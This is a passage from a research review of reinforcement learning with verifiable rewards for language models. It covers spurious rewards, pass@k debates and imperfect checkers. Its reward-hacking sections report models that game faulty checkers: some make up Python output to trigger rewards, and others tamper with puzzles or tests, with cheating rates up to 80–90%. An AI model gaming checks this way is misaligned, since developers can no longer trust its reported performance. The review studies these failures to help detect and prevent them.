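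A few training runs also can't show whether clipping changes the average final score. If final scores had a standard deviation of 10 points between seeds, a comparison of six runs with clipping and six without would have a margin of error of about 11 points. With 20 runs of each kind, the margin would still be about 6 points.

A decisive experiment would train the same model with one prompt and one software package, using at least 20 seeds for each of four settings: no clipping, the lower limit only, the upper limit only, and both. Every run would make the same number of updates per batch, and the researchers would report the average final score for each setting, including runs that collapsed. If Shao and colleagues are right, the average score should rise with the upper limit and stay flat without clipping. If chance explains the gains, the four averages should be similar, and scores should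 vary widely within each setting. Repeating the experiment with a prompt that already works well for the untrained model would show how much of any gain is recovery from a poor start.

Park and colleagues' copying method would allow a first test that takes less compute. Researchers could make two copies of a model partway through random-reward training and give both the same rollouts and coin tosses, with clipping on in one and off in the other. The noise would be nearly the same in both, so the difference between them would isolate the effect of clipping. Averaged over many sets of coin tosses, that difference would show whether clipping makes correct answers more likely or only favors answers that were already likely. This question is still open because Park and colleagues used correct rewards and measured only entropy.

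## What correct rewards add that spurious rewards do not

Random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B nearly three quarters of the MATH-500 gain it got from correct rewards. If most of the gain needs no information about the answers, even RLVR with correct rewards may do little more than bring out what a model can already do.

Researchers make three different claims about RLVR with correct rewards:

- **It makes known answers more likely.** A model that solved a problem in four attempts out of ten now solves it in nine.
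- **It combines known skills.** A model can find the distance between two points and can write the equation of a circle, but rarely does both in one solution. Training teaches it to put them together.
- **It creates new skills.** The model learns a method that it would practically never have produced before, however often it tried.

All three could be true of different problems in the same training run. Both sides of the debate agree that training makes known answers more likely, but they disagree about whether it does anything else.

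### What an accurate reward does on average

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, calculate how GRPO treats sound and unsound reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts whose reasoning is sound, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning earns the reward, $\beta$ the chance that unsound reasoning does, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. In large groups, the average advantages are

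$$\text{sound: }\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad \text{unsound: }-\frac{p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose 40% of rollouts reason soundly ($p = 0.4$), and sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time ($\alpha = 0.9$) and unsound reasoning 30% of the time ($\beta = 0.3$). The average advantages are then about +0.72 for sound reasoning and −0.48 for unsound reasoning. A reward that checks only the final answer therefore still favours sound reasoning on average, as long as it succeeds more often than unsound reasoning. If a coin toss decides the reward, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal and both average advantages are zero. The formula describes only reasoning that the model already samples, so if $p$ is zero, there is no sound reasoning to reinforce.

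Studies that trained the same model with each kind of reward have found large differences between them. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, correct rewards kept a clear lead over spurious ones on the 2025 AIME. On the Fudan team's RandomCalculation problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, correct rewards helped an OLMo 2 snapshot from the end of pretraining far more than random rewards did.

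These comparisons show that correct rewards contribute something that spurious rewards can't. The model may not have learned a new skill, though, because an accurate reward is also better at reinforcing the most useful of its existing habits.

MATH-500 is a poor test of whether training teaches a model new skills. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before RL training, solved 96.2% of the problems at least once when given 256 attempts at each. Only 19 of the 500 problems remained unsolved, so nearly all of any gain on such a benchmark has to come from more reliably solving problems the model could already solve.

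### The pass@k argument

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) made the best-known case that this kind of training does not teach models new skills. It appeared two months before *Spurious Rewards*. Yue, Chen and colleagues reasoned that if a model had learned to solve new problems, it should solve more problems than its base model even when both get many attempts. They therefore compared the two by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, with $k$ in the hundreds.

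Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. For example, a model might solve problem A in 40% of attempts and problem B in 2% before training, then solve A in 80% of attempts and never solve B after training.

| Attempts per problem | Pass@k before training | Pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 47.4% | 49.9% |
| 16 | 63.8% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

The trained model is almost twice as good as the untrained model with one attempt. By 16 attempts, the untrained model is ahead because it sometimes solves B.

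Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook their trained versions when both were given enough attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models from both the Qwen and Llama families. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. In their own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

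They also checked whether the base model was guessing. They read the reasoning behind every correct answer to the hardest GSM8K problems each model could solve. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. For contrast, they tested a model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on written solutions from the much stronger R1, a method called *distillation*. It scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly argues that, without outside help in exploring, RLVR mainly reweights responses the model already samples.

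Pass@k can only show that a skill is new relative to some number of attempts. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random typing would solve every problem given enough attempts. A solution that a model finds only once in 1,000 attempts is also of little use unless something can pick out the right attempt. Making such rare successes reliable may matter more in practice than the phrase "already present in the base model" suggests.

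### Counting only sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues object that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers, and that luck matters more as the number of attempts grows. Their alternative, *CoT-Pass@K*, counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both the right answer and a sound chain of thought.

"Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs" compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with correct rewards. On pass@k, the base model again caught up with the trained model as the number of attempts grew. The paper also used CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B judged each chain of thought several times. On this measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME questions at every number of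 attempts up to 1,024.

The advantage was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC, where the base model soon found sound solutions too. It disappeared on Minerva, which includes many physics problems unlike those in training. The results therefore support a gain on hard competition mathematics, but not on every benchmark.

Wen and colleagues name the automated judge as a main limitation, although they checked some of its decisions by hand. Their hand checks also seem to conflict with those of Yue and colleagues. Wen and colleagues saw the base model often reach right answers through flawed reasoning, whereas Yue and colleagues found at least one sound solution for most of the hard problems they checked. Both findings can be right, since a model may produce many flawed solutions and one sound one, but CoT-Pass@K is meant to give full credit for that one. The teams studied different models, so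 their checks don't show which measure is more accurate.

### Which crossings are real

A small drop in pass@k can be noise. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, and concludes that RLVR does not expand what a model can solve. On a 30-question test, the pass@64 drop would amount to one question.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) retested nine public models against their base models. It counted a crossing only if the trained model was significantly ahead at some number of attempts and significantly behind at a larger one. At token limits like those in earlier work, only one of the nine models passed, and that narrow pass did not survive correction for multiple tests. Three of the four models taken from Yue and colleagues' study failed outright. The models that failed may still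 have small crossings, because the tests often had little power to detect them.

Part of one trained model's lead over its base model also came from finishing more of its responses within the token limit. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the base model ran out of space in 30.6% of its responses and the trained model in 12.2%.

Yang then used a limit of 32,768 tokens and 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with one of the main reinforcement learning training sets. Each model made 128 attempts per problem.

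| Trained model | Lead over base model at 1 attempt (points) | Lead at 128 attempts (points) | Supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 5.3 | 0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 | −0.1 | No |

The problems included AMC and 2024 AIME questions, which related Qwen models can partly recite, so leaked answers may still have helped the base models.

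The losses came from a small number of problems. The base model solved each of two AIME questions in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained ProRL model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. Hard problems became easier on average, but the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer to 2–3% of the problems that the base model could solve. It usually failed to solve these even when Yang supplied the opening of a correct solution.

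*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that if training raises a model's pass@1, the base model must still overtake it on pass@k once k is large enough. The proof assumes that raising the success rate on some problems lowers it on others, and that the hardest problem is one of those where it falls. Yang's results suggest that real training often raises the success rate on hard problems and lowers it on a few, so the second assumption may not hold in every run.

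Yang also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B directly. All four GRPO runs fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. A model fine-tuned on example solutions stayed ahead throughout.

### Gains that losses can hide

Pass@k can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems, because losses on other problems can outweigh those gains. For example, the score falls if training makes 10 problems solvable and 20 others unsolvable.

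Chen, Zheng and colleagues looked for such hidden gains in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training with correct rewards and GRPO raised pass@1 on MATH-500 from 64.5% to 77.5% and lowered pass@256 from 96.2% to 93.0%. Some problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable.

Part of this movement is due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% probability of failing 256 times in a row, and may then solve it at least once in the next 256 attempts without having learned anything.

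Their second experiment avoids this problem by comparing scores on whole benchmarks. They updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts were wrong, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the model learns nothing from such groups. This version skipped the subtraction and gave every wrong rollout a reward of −1, which pushed the model away from its usual mistakes. Training with verifier rewards can therefore increase breadth, even if the standard algorithm tends to reduce it.

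### Correct rewards against mere confidence

If correct rewards only make a model's likely answers more likely, rewarding likely answers directly should work as well. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) tested this in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* by training the same models in the same way with two rewards. One rewarded correct answers. The other was higher for responses to which the base model assigned a higher probability, whether or not they were correct.

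When the researchers took the best point in training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 66.8% on MATH-500 with correct rewards and 63.5% with the probability reward. By the end of training, the scores were 66.9% and 19.6%. The probability reward favoured very short responses, because each extra token makes a response less probable. On the harder AIME and HMMT competition problems, where the researchers used a newer Qwen3 model, correct rewards were consistently better than every form of sharpening.

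Spurious rewards showed the same pattern on easier and harder problems. Confidence is a good substitute for correctness when the model's most likely answer is usually right.

Zhang and colleagues reached a similar result without training. They used *power sampling*, which favours whole responses to which the base model assigns high probability. It raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while training with correct rewards raised it to 84.4%. Power sampling gave no consistent gain on AIME, but it also produced more responses there without a final answer, so a better sampler might improve scores more.

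### Teaching a model to combine what it knows

The evidence that training can combine skills is stronger than the evidence that it creates them. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied the number puzzle Countdown, representing each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than those in the training set and used tree shapes that had not occurred in training, though they remained weak on some lopsided shapes.

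*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 69.4% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on single problems. Both runs used correct rewards, so the difference came from the choice of problems.

*OMEGA* (2025) found less transfer. Training on separate skills improved each of them but did not help with problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. On problems that needed a different strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. None of these three studies included a spurious reward as a control, so they show what training with correct rewards can do, but not how much of the effect depends on the rewards being correct.

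More detailed rewards can also help. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one problem from the 2025 AIME, which the model solved in 3.9% of attempts before training. A reward for the right answer raised this to 10.2%. A reward that also gave partial credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%, and some of the resulting solutions combined steps differently from the reference solution.

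The paper presents this as evidence against the view that reinforcement learning can only select from what a model already does. By Yue and colleagues' measure, however, the model could already solve the problem, because a model that succeeds 3.9% of the time has a 99% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts. When the researchers first trained the model to avoid the correct answer, so that it never succeeded, partial credit taught it many of the steps but no complete solution. They also tested the model on the same problem they had trained it on. The experiment therefore shows that better feedback can teach a model to routinely find a solution it previously found only rarely, which is a large practical gain but a narrower one than a new general skill.

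### Longer and larger training

Most spurious-reward runs lasted a few hundred steps on models with at most 8 billion parameters, so we can't infer from them what training achieves after thousands of steps or on much larger models. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that how severe the limit is depends on the starting model, the task and the length of training.

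*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, made the main argument for longer training. It reported that prolonged reinforcement learning produced strategies that the base model could not reach even with extensive sampling. Yang's later test on competition mathematics complicates this, because the ProRL model fell behind its base model somewhere between 12 and 63 attempts per problem. But a net loss on that test doesn't rule out new strategies on particular problems or on other tasks.

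Training for more steps is not enough by itself. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), extending a run caused a sharp drop in performance on programming problems, and the researchers had to reset parts of the training process before continuing. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains from ProRL shrank after thousands of steps and the model sometimes got worse. In Chen, Zheng and colleagues' much shorter runs, the last three quarters of training raised pass@1 on two hard benchmarks by 0.4 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.6 points.

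Short runs can also make correct rewards look worse than they are. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that first got worse under a limit of 8,000 tokens and needed 1,000 to 2,000 steps to recover. A study that stopped after 300 steps might have concluded that correct rewards were harmful. When the developers raised the limit to 16,000 tokens, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 55% to 62% within 500 steps. Because the token limit also changed, the rise can't be attributed to longer training alone.

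The largest recent runs change even more factors at once. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a fundamental leap in its larger model's abilities after $2.6 million of reinforcement learning on thousands of GPUs. That run increased computing power, task variety and grading effort together, so the result shows that the whole recipe works at that scale, but not how much of the gain came from accurate rewards.

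*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison on a 120-billion-parameter model. The researchers used the same tasks and settings to test the model before and after training, which removes much of the doubt about starting scores. Its success rate on AutomationBench, a set of office tasks, rose from 14.8% to 27.5%. Before training, the model often acted without looking for the information it needed. It never opened the inbox or the Slack messages in 74.3% of tasks, and training cut this to 41.2%.

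Looking before acting is valuable, but the model presumably already knew how to open an inbox. Rewarding it for doing so, whatever happened next, might have produced part of the gain. The study compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so it doesn't show how large that part would be. Measuring it would require a second run on the same tasks with the rewards shuffled among the rollouts.

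## When training exploits errors in the checker

Experiments with correct rewards depend on a checker that is nearly always right. Many checkers are less reliable, and the harm they do depends on whether their mistakes follow a pattern. Random mistakes, like a coin-toss reward, can only bring out behaviour the model already has. But if a checker consistently accepts wrong answers that contain some feature, such as a particular phrase, training can teach the model to produce that feature instead of solving the problem.

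### False positives and false negatives

A *false positive* is a wrong response that the checker accepts, such as a program that passes a test suite of three inputs but fails on a fourth. A *false negative* is a correct response that the checker rejects, such as 0.5 when the answer key says 1/2 and the checker compares text.

Gupta and Joshi collected measured error rates for many checkers. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. When test suites for programs err, they usually accept incorrect programs, although tests written by a language model can also reject correct ones.

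### Random errors and the reward gap

Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers at rate $a$ and rejects right ones at rate $b$, and nothing else about the problem or the response affects its mistakes. Right answers then earn an average reward of $1-b$ and wrong answers earn $a$. The gap between them is

$$(1-b)-a=1-a-b.$$

With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$, right answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, so the gap is 0.7 instead of the 1 that a perfect checker would give. Training still favours right answers, but less strongly. If half the rollouts in a large group are right, their average advantage is about 1.41 higher than that of the wrong ones, compared with 2 higher under a perfect checker.

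When $a+b$ reaches 1, the gap disappears. For example, a checker that accepts 70% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones gives both an average reward of 0.7, so the reward carries no information about which answers are right. If $a+b$ exceeds 1, wrong answers get a higher average reward than right ones, and training reinforces them.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of GRPO around this gap. It predicts that random errors slow learning but don't change the final result, as long as the gap is positive. They tested this prediction by randomly changing the checker's verdicts while training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with five runs per setting. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

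| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Gap | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Accuracy was lower in runs with a smaller gap, as the mathematical model predicts. But every run stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment can't show whether the runs with errors would have caught up. With a gap of zero, accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, whereas coin-toss rewards had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by more than 20 points. The mathematical model leaves out two of the proposed causes of that larger gain. It assumes updates so small that clipping has no appreciable effect, and it has no term for a poor starting prompt.

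False positives do more harm than false negatives, even when the checker's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers differ by the same 0.3. One possible explanation is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. On a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, a checker that rejects 70% of right answers gives few rewards, so the standard deviation is small and right answers get an average advantage about 1.56 higher than wrong ones. If the checker instead accepts 70% of wrong answers, rewards vary much more and the difference falls to 0.68.

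How random errors are grouped also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python problems and inverted the test results of every rollout in some groups. Inverting a whole group's results reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so at an inversion rate of $p$ the average advantage is $1-2p$ times its true value. At rates up to 20%, the model stayed within one point of the 89.0% it scored with error-free tests. The 95% interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 better, so a larger loss is possible. Inverting the results of individual rollouts seemed to do more harm. At a rate of 10%, the best score averaged 86.4%, against 89.1% for whole groups, though the lower figure comes from only two runs.

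Tolerance of reward errors also differs between model families. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen tolerated up to 70% corrupted labels in mathematics and science, while Llama degraded at 50%. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which inverting the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final MATH-500 score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though the gap there is still 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning.

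The Qwen result is weaker evidence of tolerance than it looks. Qwen2.5-7B also improves on MATH-500 when the labels are wrong, so a high score doesn't show that the model learned from the information left in the rewards. This problem affects most of the literature, since 44 of the 46 model-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used Qwen.

### Errors that follow a pattern

The formula treats the error rates as fixed, but training can change them if the checker's mistakes depend on what the model writes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this on decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where they could always compute the right answer. They started with a perfect checker, added one kind of error at a time and trained two models from different families. The table shows accuracy on 500 new sums, averaged over 16 attempts at each.

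| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
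| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2% at the sampling temperature used in training. Training with random errors or patterned false negatives mostly left them close to their results with an error-free checker, while patterned false positives left them much further below those results.

When a checker consistently rejects a certain kind of correct answer, a model can get around the error by changing its style. In one test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to write answers whose language the detection program misidentified. Both models still improved at math, but later than usual.

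Patterned false positives stop the model from learning. When the checker accepted answers near the right value, the false-positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every rollout then earned the same reward, so the advantages were zero and training did little to make the model more precise.

The gap formula can explain this plateau, because $1-a-b$ approaches zero as $a$ approaches 1, but it can't explain the collapse with "python". That checker never rejected a right answer, so $b$ was 0 and the gap could not become negative. The formula averages over all wrong answers, but the checker rewarded only the wrong answers that contained the word "python". Writing code always earned the reward, while working out the sum earned it only when the answer was right. The models therefore learned to write Python-like code and make up its output, which was usually wrong.

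Nearly the same reward had raised the scores of Shao and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Math models, which are good at predicting a program's output, but it strengthened a harmful habit in Egashira and colleagues' models. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the rewarded word during training, and it learned about as well as it did with a perfect checker.

### Predicting which errors do harm

To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a feature $t$, such as a phrase, as

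$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}A_i^{*},$$

where $S_t$ is the set of responses containing the feature and $A_i^{*}$ is the advantage that a perfect checker would give response $i$. In the earlier example, the four rollouts had advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. A phrase found in rollouts 1, 3 and 4 has a conditional advantage of about +0.33, and one found only in rollouts 2 and 3 has −1. A positive value means that responses with the phrase are right more often than average.

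They then trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time with a checker that accepted any response containing a different three-word phrase. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common phrases with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before doing any damage. Two phrases with nearly the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14, show how much the starting frequency matters. The first appeared in 12.8% of responses before training, and true accuracy ended at 2%. The second appeared in 5.9%, and true accuracy ended at 89%. Each phrase had only one run, so individual results may be partly luck.

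The checker's overall error rate predicts these outcomes poorly. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the accepted range to values on one side of the right answer, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the models ended up worse. The one-sided range probably pushed them towards overestimating or underestimating.

It also matters whether the checker accepts the same wrong answer on many problems. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update on one can change its answers to others. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in a tiny model with about 100,000 parameters and 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right product and one wrong number, so the false-positive rate stayed fixed while they varied how many problems shared the same wrong number.

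Before training, about 12.8% of the answers the checker accepted were wrong. When each wrong number earned a reward on only one problem, the wrong share fell to 2.5%, because training on the other 63 problems made the model less likely to give that number. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong number, the wrong share averaged 16.0%, and true accuracy was 84.0% instead of 97.4%. One very bad run raised that average, and the median was 11%, slightly below the starting level. But at the next higher learning rate, the wrong share rose in all ten runs.

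Two ways of repairing the checker removed equally many errors but led to accuracies up to 38 points apart. Li and colleagues conclude that developers should first look for mistakes that the checker accepts and the model already repeats across problems. The recommendation is plausible for larger models too, but the evidence comes from one very small model.

### Reward hacking in programming tasks

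*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes its signature as average reward rising while performance on the intended task falls. Plesner and colleagues saw this pattern when they replaced their program tests with a judge, a 4-billion-parameter language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The predicted scores rose during training, but real test scores peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, real test scores peaked at 87.1%, close to the 90.0% reached by training with real tests. The researchers did only one run with each judge and did not establish how the trained model was exploiting the smaller one.

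Training with a faulty checker does not always teach a model to exploit its errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) studied errors already present in a widely used set of program tests. It reports that these errors inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20, and that the model did not learn to exploit them more over 800 steps.

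*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an easier way to exploit the checker. The models had to solve number puzzles by completing a program, but they could also tamper with the puzzle or its test. The reward depended on the test, and the researchers separately checked whether the model had solved the original puzzle. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat.

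The researchers then took the six models that hadn't cheated, fine-tuned them on about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, and repeated the reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of these solutions cheated. This time, cheating peaked at 80–90% of responses for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B but stayed near zero for Llama-3.1-8B.

Despite this apparent difference between families, the examples a model sees before reinforcement learning may matter more. In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned smaller models on 2,000 solutions, 5–20% of which cheated. After reinforcement learning, Llama-3.2-3B cheated about 80% of the time, while Qwen2.5-3B cheated between 19% and about 50% of the time. Llama models can therefore learn to exploit a faulty checker.

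### Training methods for imperfect checkers

If the error rates are known and the errors are random, a simple formula can restore the gap. Replacing the observed reward $r$ with

$$\hat r=\frac{r-a}{1-a-b}$$

gives right answers an average reward of 1 and wrong answers 0. With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$, an accepted response earns about 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this change, so Gupta and Joshi note that such methods apply the correction after that step. A related method failed when the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi also found no test of these corrections against errors that a model can exploit.

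Another approach is to learn only from rejections, because a program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, while one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) found that 20.7% of Qwen3-4B's programs that passed the public tests on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, were wrong. On TACO, another set, the figure was 64.5%.

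NOPO makes rejected responses less likely and never directly rewards accepted ones. The penalty weakens once a response is less likely than it was under the original model. It also depends on how many rollouts in the group passed. If 12 of 16 passed, the four failures get a weight of 0.75. If none passed, NOPO ignores the group because the model has produced no better alternative.

Qwen3-4B averaged 46.9% on pass@16 across five programming, logic and mathematics benchmarks before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO. Both methods used the same incomplete checks. NOPO also improved results on programming benchmarks not used in its training, where GRPO gave no average gain.

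The disadvantage appears when the model has only one attempt. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results on CodeContests.

| Attempts per problem | Untrained | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

On LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, NOPO's single-attempt score was slightly below the untrained model's. The method helps the model find more solutions but barely makes it more reliable. It also needs a checker that catches many mistakes. GRPO beat it only for Qwen3-8B on a mathematics benchmark where the checker caught 8.8% of wrong answers. Xu and colleagues tested only Qwen3 models.

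Developers can also use a trusted checker for some of the training steps. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using one every tenth step largely repaired the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using one every second step. The models usually kept writing the phrase that fooled the faulty checker, but they combined it with correct reasoning. Because the faulty checker then accepted every answer, the models learned only from the trusted steps.

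## How to test whether a gain is a new skill

A model's score can rise after training because the model has learned a new skill. It can also rise by chance, or because the model now puts its answers where the scoring program can read them, recalls test questions it has seen before, or uses an old habit more often. Researchers can test for each of these explanations separately. The table starts with tests that need no extra training.

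| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Give the untrained model its best prompt | The model only learned to handle the prompt | Whether the rest of the gain is skill, memory or habit |
| Cut test questions short and see whether the model completes them | The model knows the questions by heart | Leaks that the model can't recite, and whether recall raised the score |
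| Write or generate new problems | The model recalls specific answers | Whether the new problems need the same skill |
| Change the numbers and wording of old problems | The model depends on the exact question | Whether it applies a memorised method blindly |
| Count successes over many attempts (pass@k) | Training only made frequent successes more frequent | Lucky guesses, and solutions too rare to appear |
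| Track habits such as code use | One visible habit explains the gain | Habits that nobody measured |
| Test a different kind of task | The gain is confined to the training task | Whether only the answer format carried over |
| Train with format-only and random rewards | Any training on these prompts would have done as well | Whether the control run's own gain is real |
| Repeat the training with several seeds | One run was lucky | Faults that all the runs share, such as a bad prompt |
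| Repeat it on several model families | The result is a quirk of one family | Why the families differ |

### Baselines and control runs

Untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B has scored from 49.4% to 72.2% on MATH-500, depending on the test set-up. To compare the untrained and trained models fairly, researchers should therefore try the same set of prompts on both and compare each model's best result. They should choose each model's best prompt on one set of problems and report its score on another, because the highest of many scores is partly luck.

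Researchers should also count how often each model gives no answer, because a model can raise its overall score by attempting more questions without becoming more accurate. Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 factual questions unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left only 63. On the questions that both models attempted, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%.

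A control run should use the same prompts, number of updates and stopping rule as the main run, and differ only in the reward. A coin-toss reward doesn't match the main run perfectly, because it also changes the size of the advantages and which problems produce updates. If two of 16 rollouts are correct, correct rewards give those two an advantage of about +2.65 each, while a fair coin gives about eight rollouts advantages near +1. The coin also produces updates on problems that the model always solves, where correct rewards produce none.

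To isolate the effect of rewarding the right response rather than another one in the same group, researchers can grade the rollouts normally, shuffle the rewards within each group, and compare the result with normal training. Shuffling still lets some information through, because only problems that the model solves sometimes but not always produce updates. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) uses a related design, called a *yoked* control, in a small reward-learning experiment. One copy of a model earns rewards that depend on its answers, and a second copy receives the same rewards, episode by episode, whatever it answers.

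### New and altered problems

The truncated-question test needs a comparison, because a model might just be good at finishing questions. Tu and colleagues repeated it on SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions. Given the first 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 12.5% of them, and a small Llama 3 model did so for 19.9%. Qwen's advantage on MATH-500 evidently doesn't come from a general ability to complete questions.

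The problems used for reinforcement learning can also overlap with the test. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) checked sixteen open training collections, with about 1.67 million items, against six mathematics benchmarks. Filters that search for similar meaning often removed the wrong items. At a lenient similarity threshold of 0.80, 52 of 59 sampled removals were different problems from the benchmark problems they matched. A large number of removed items is therefore weak evidence that a training set was contaminated or that it is now clean.

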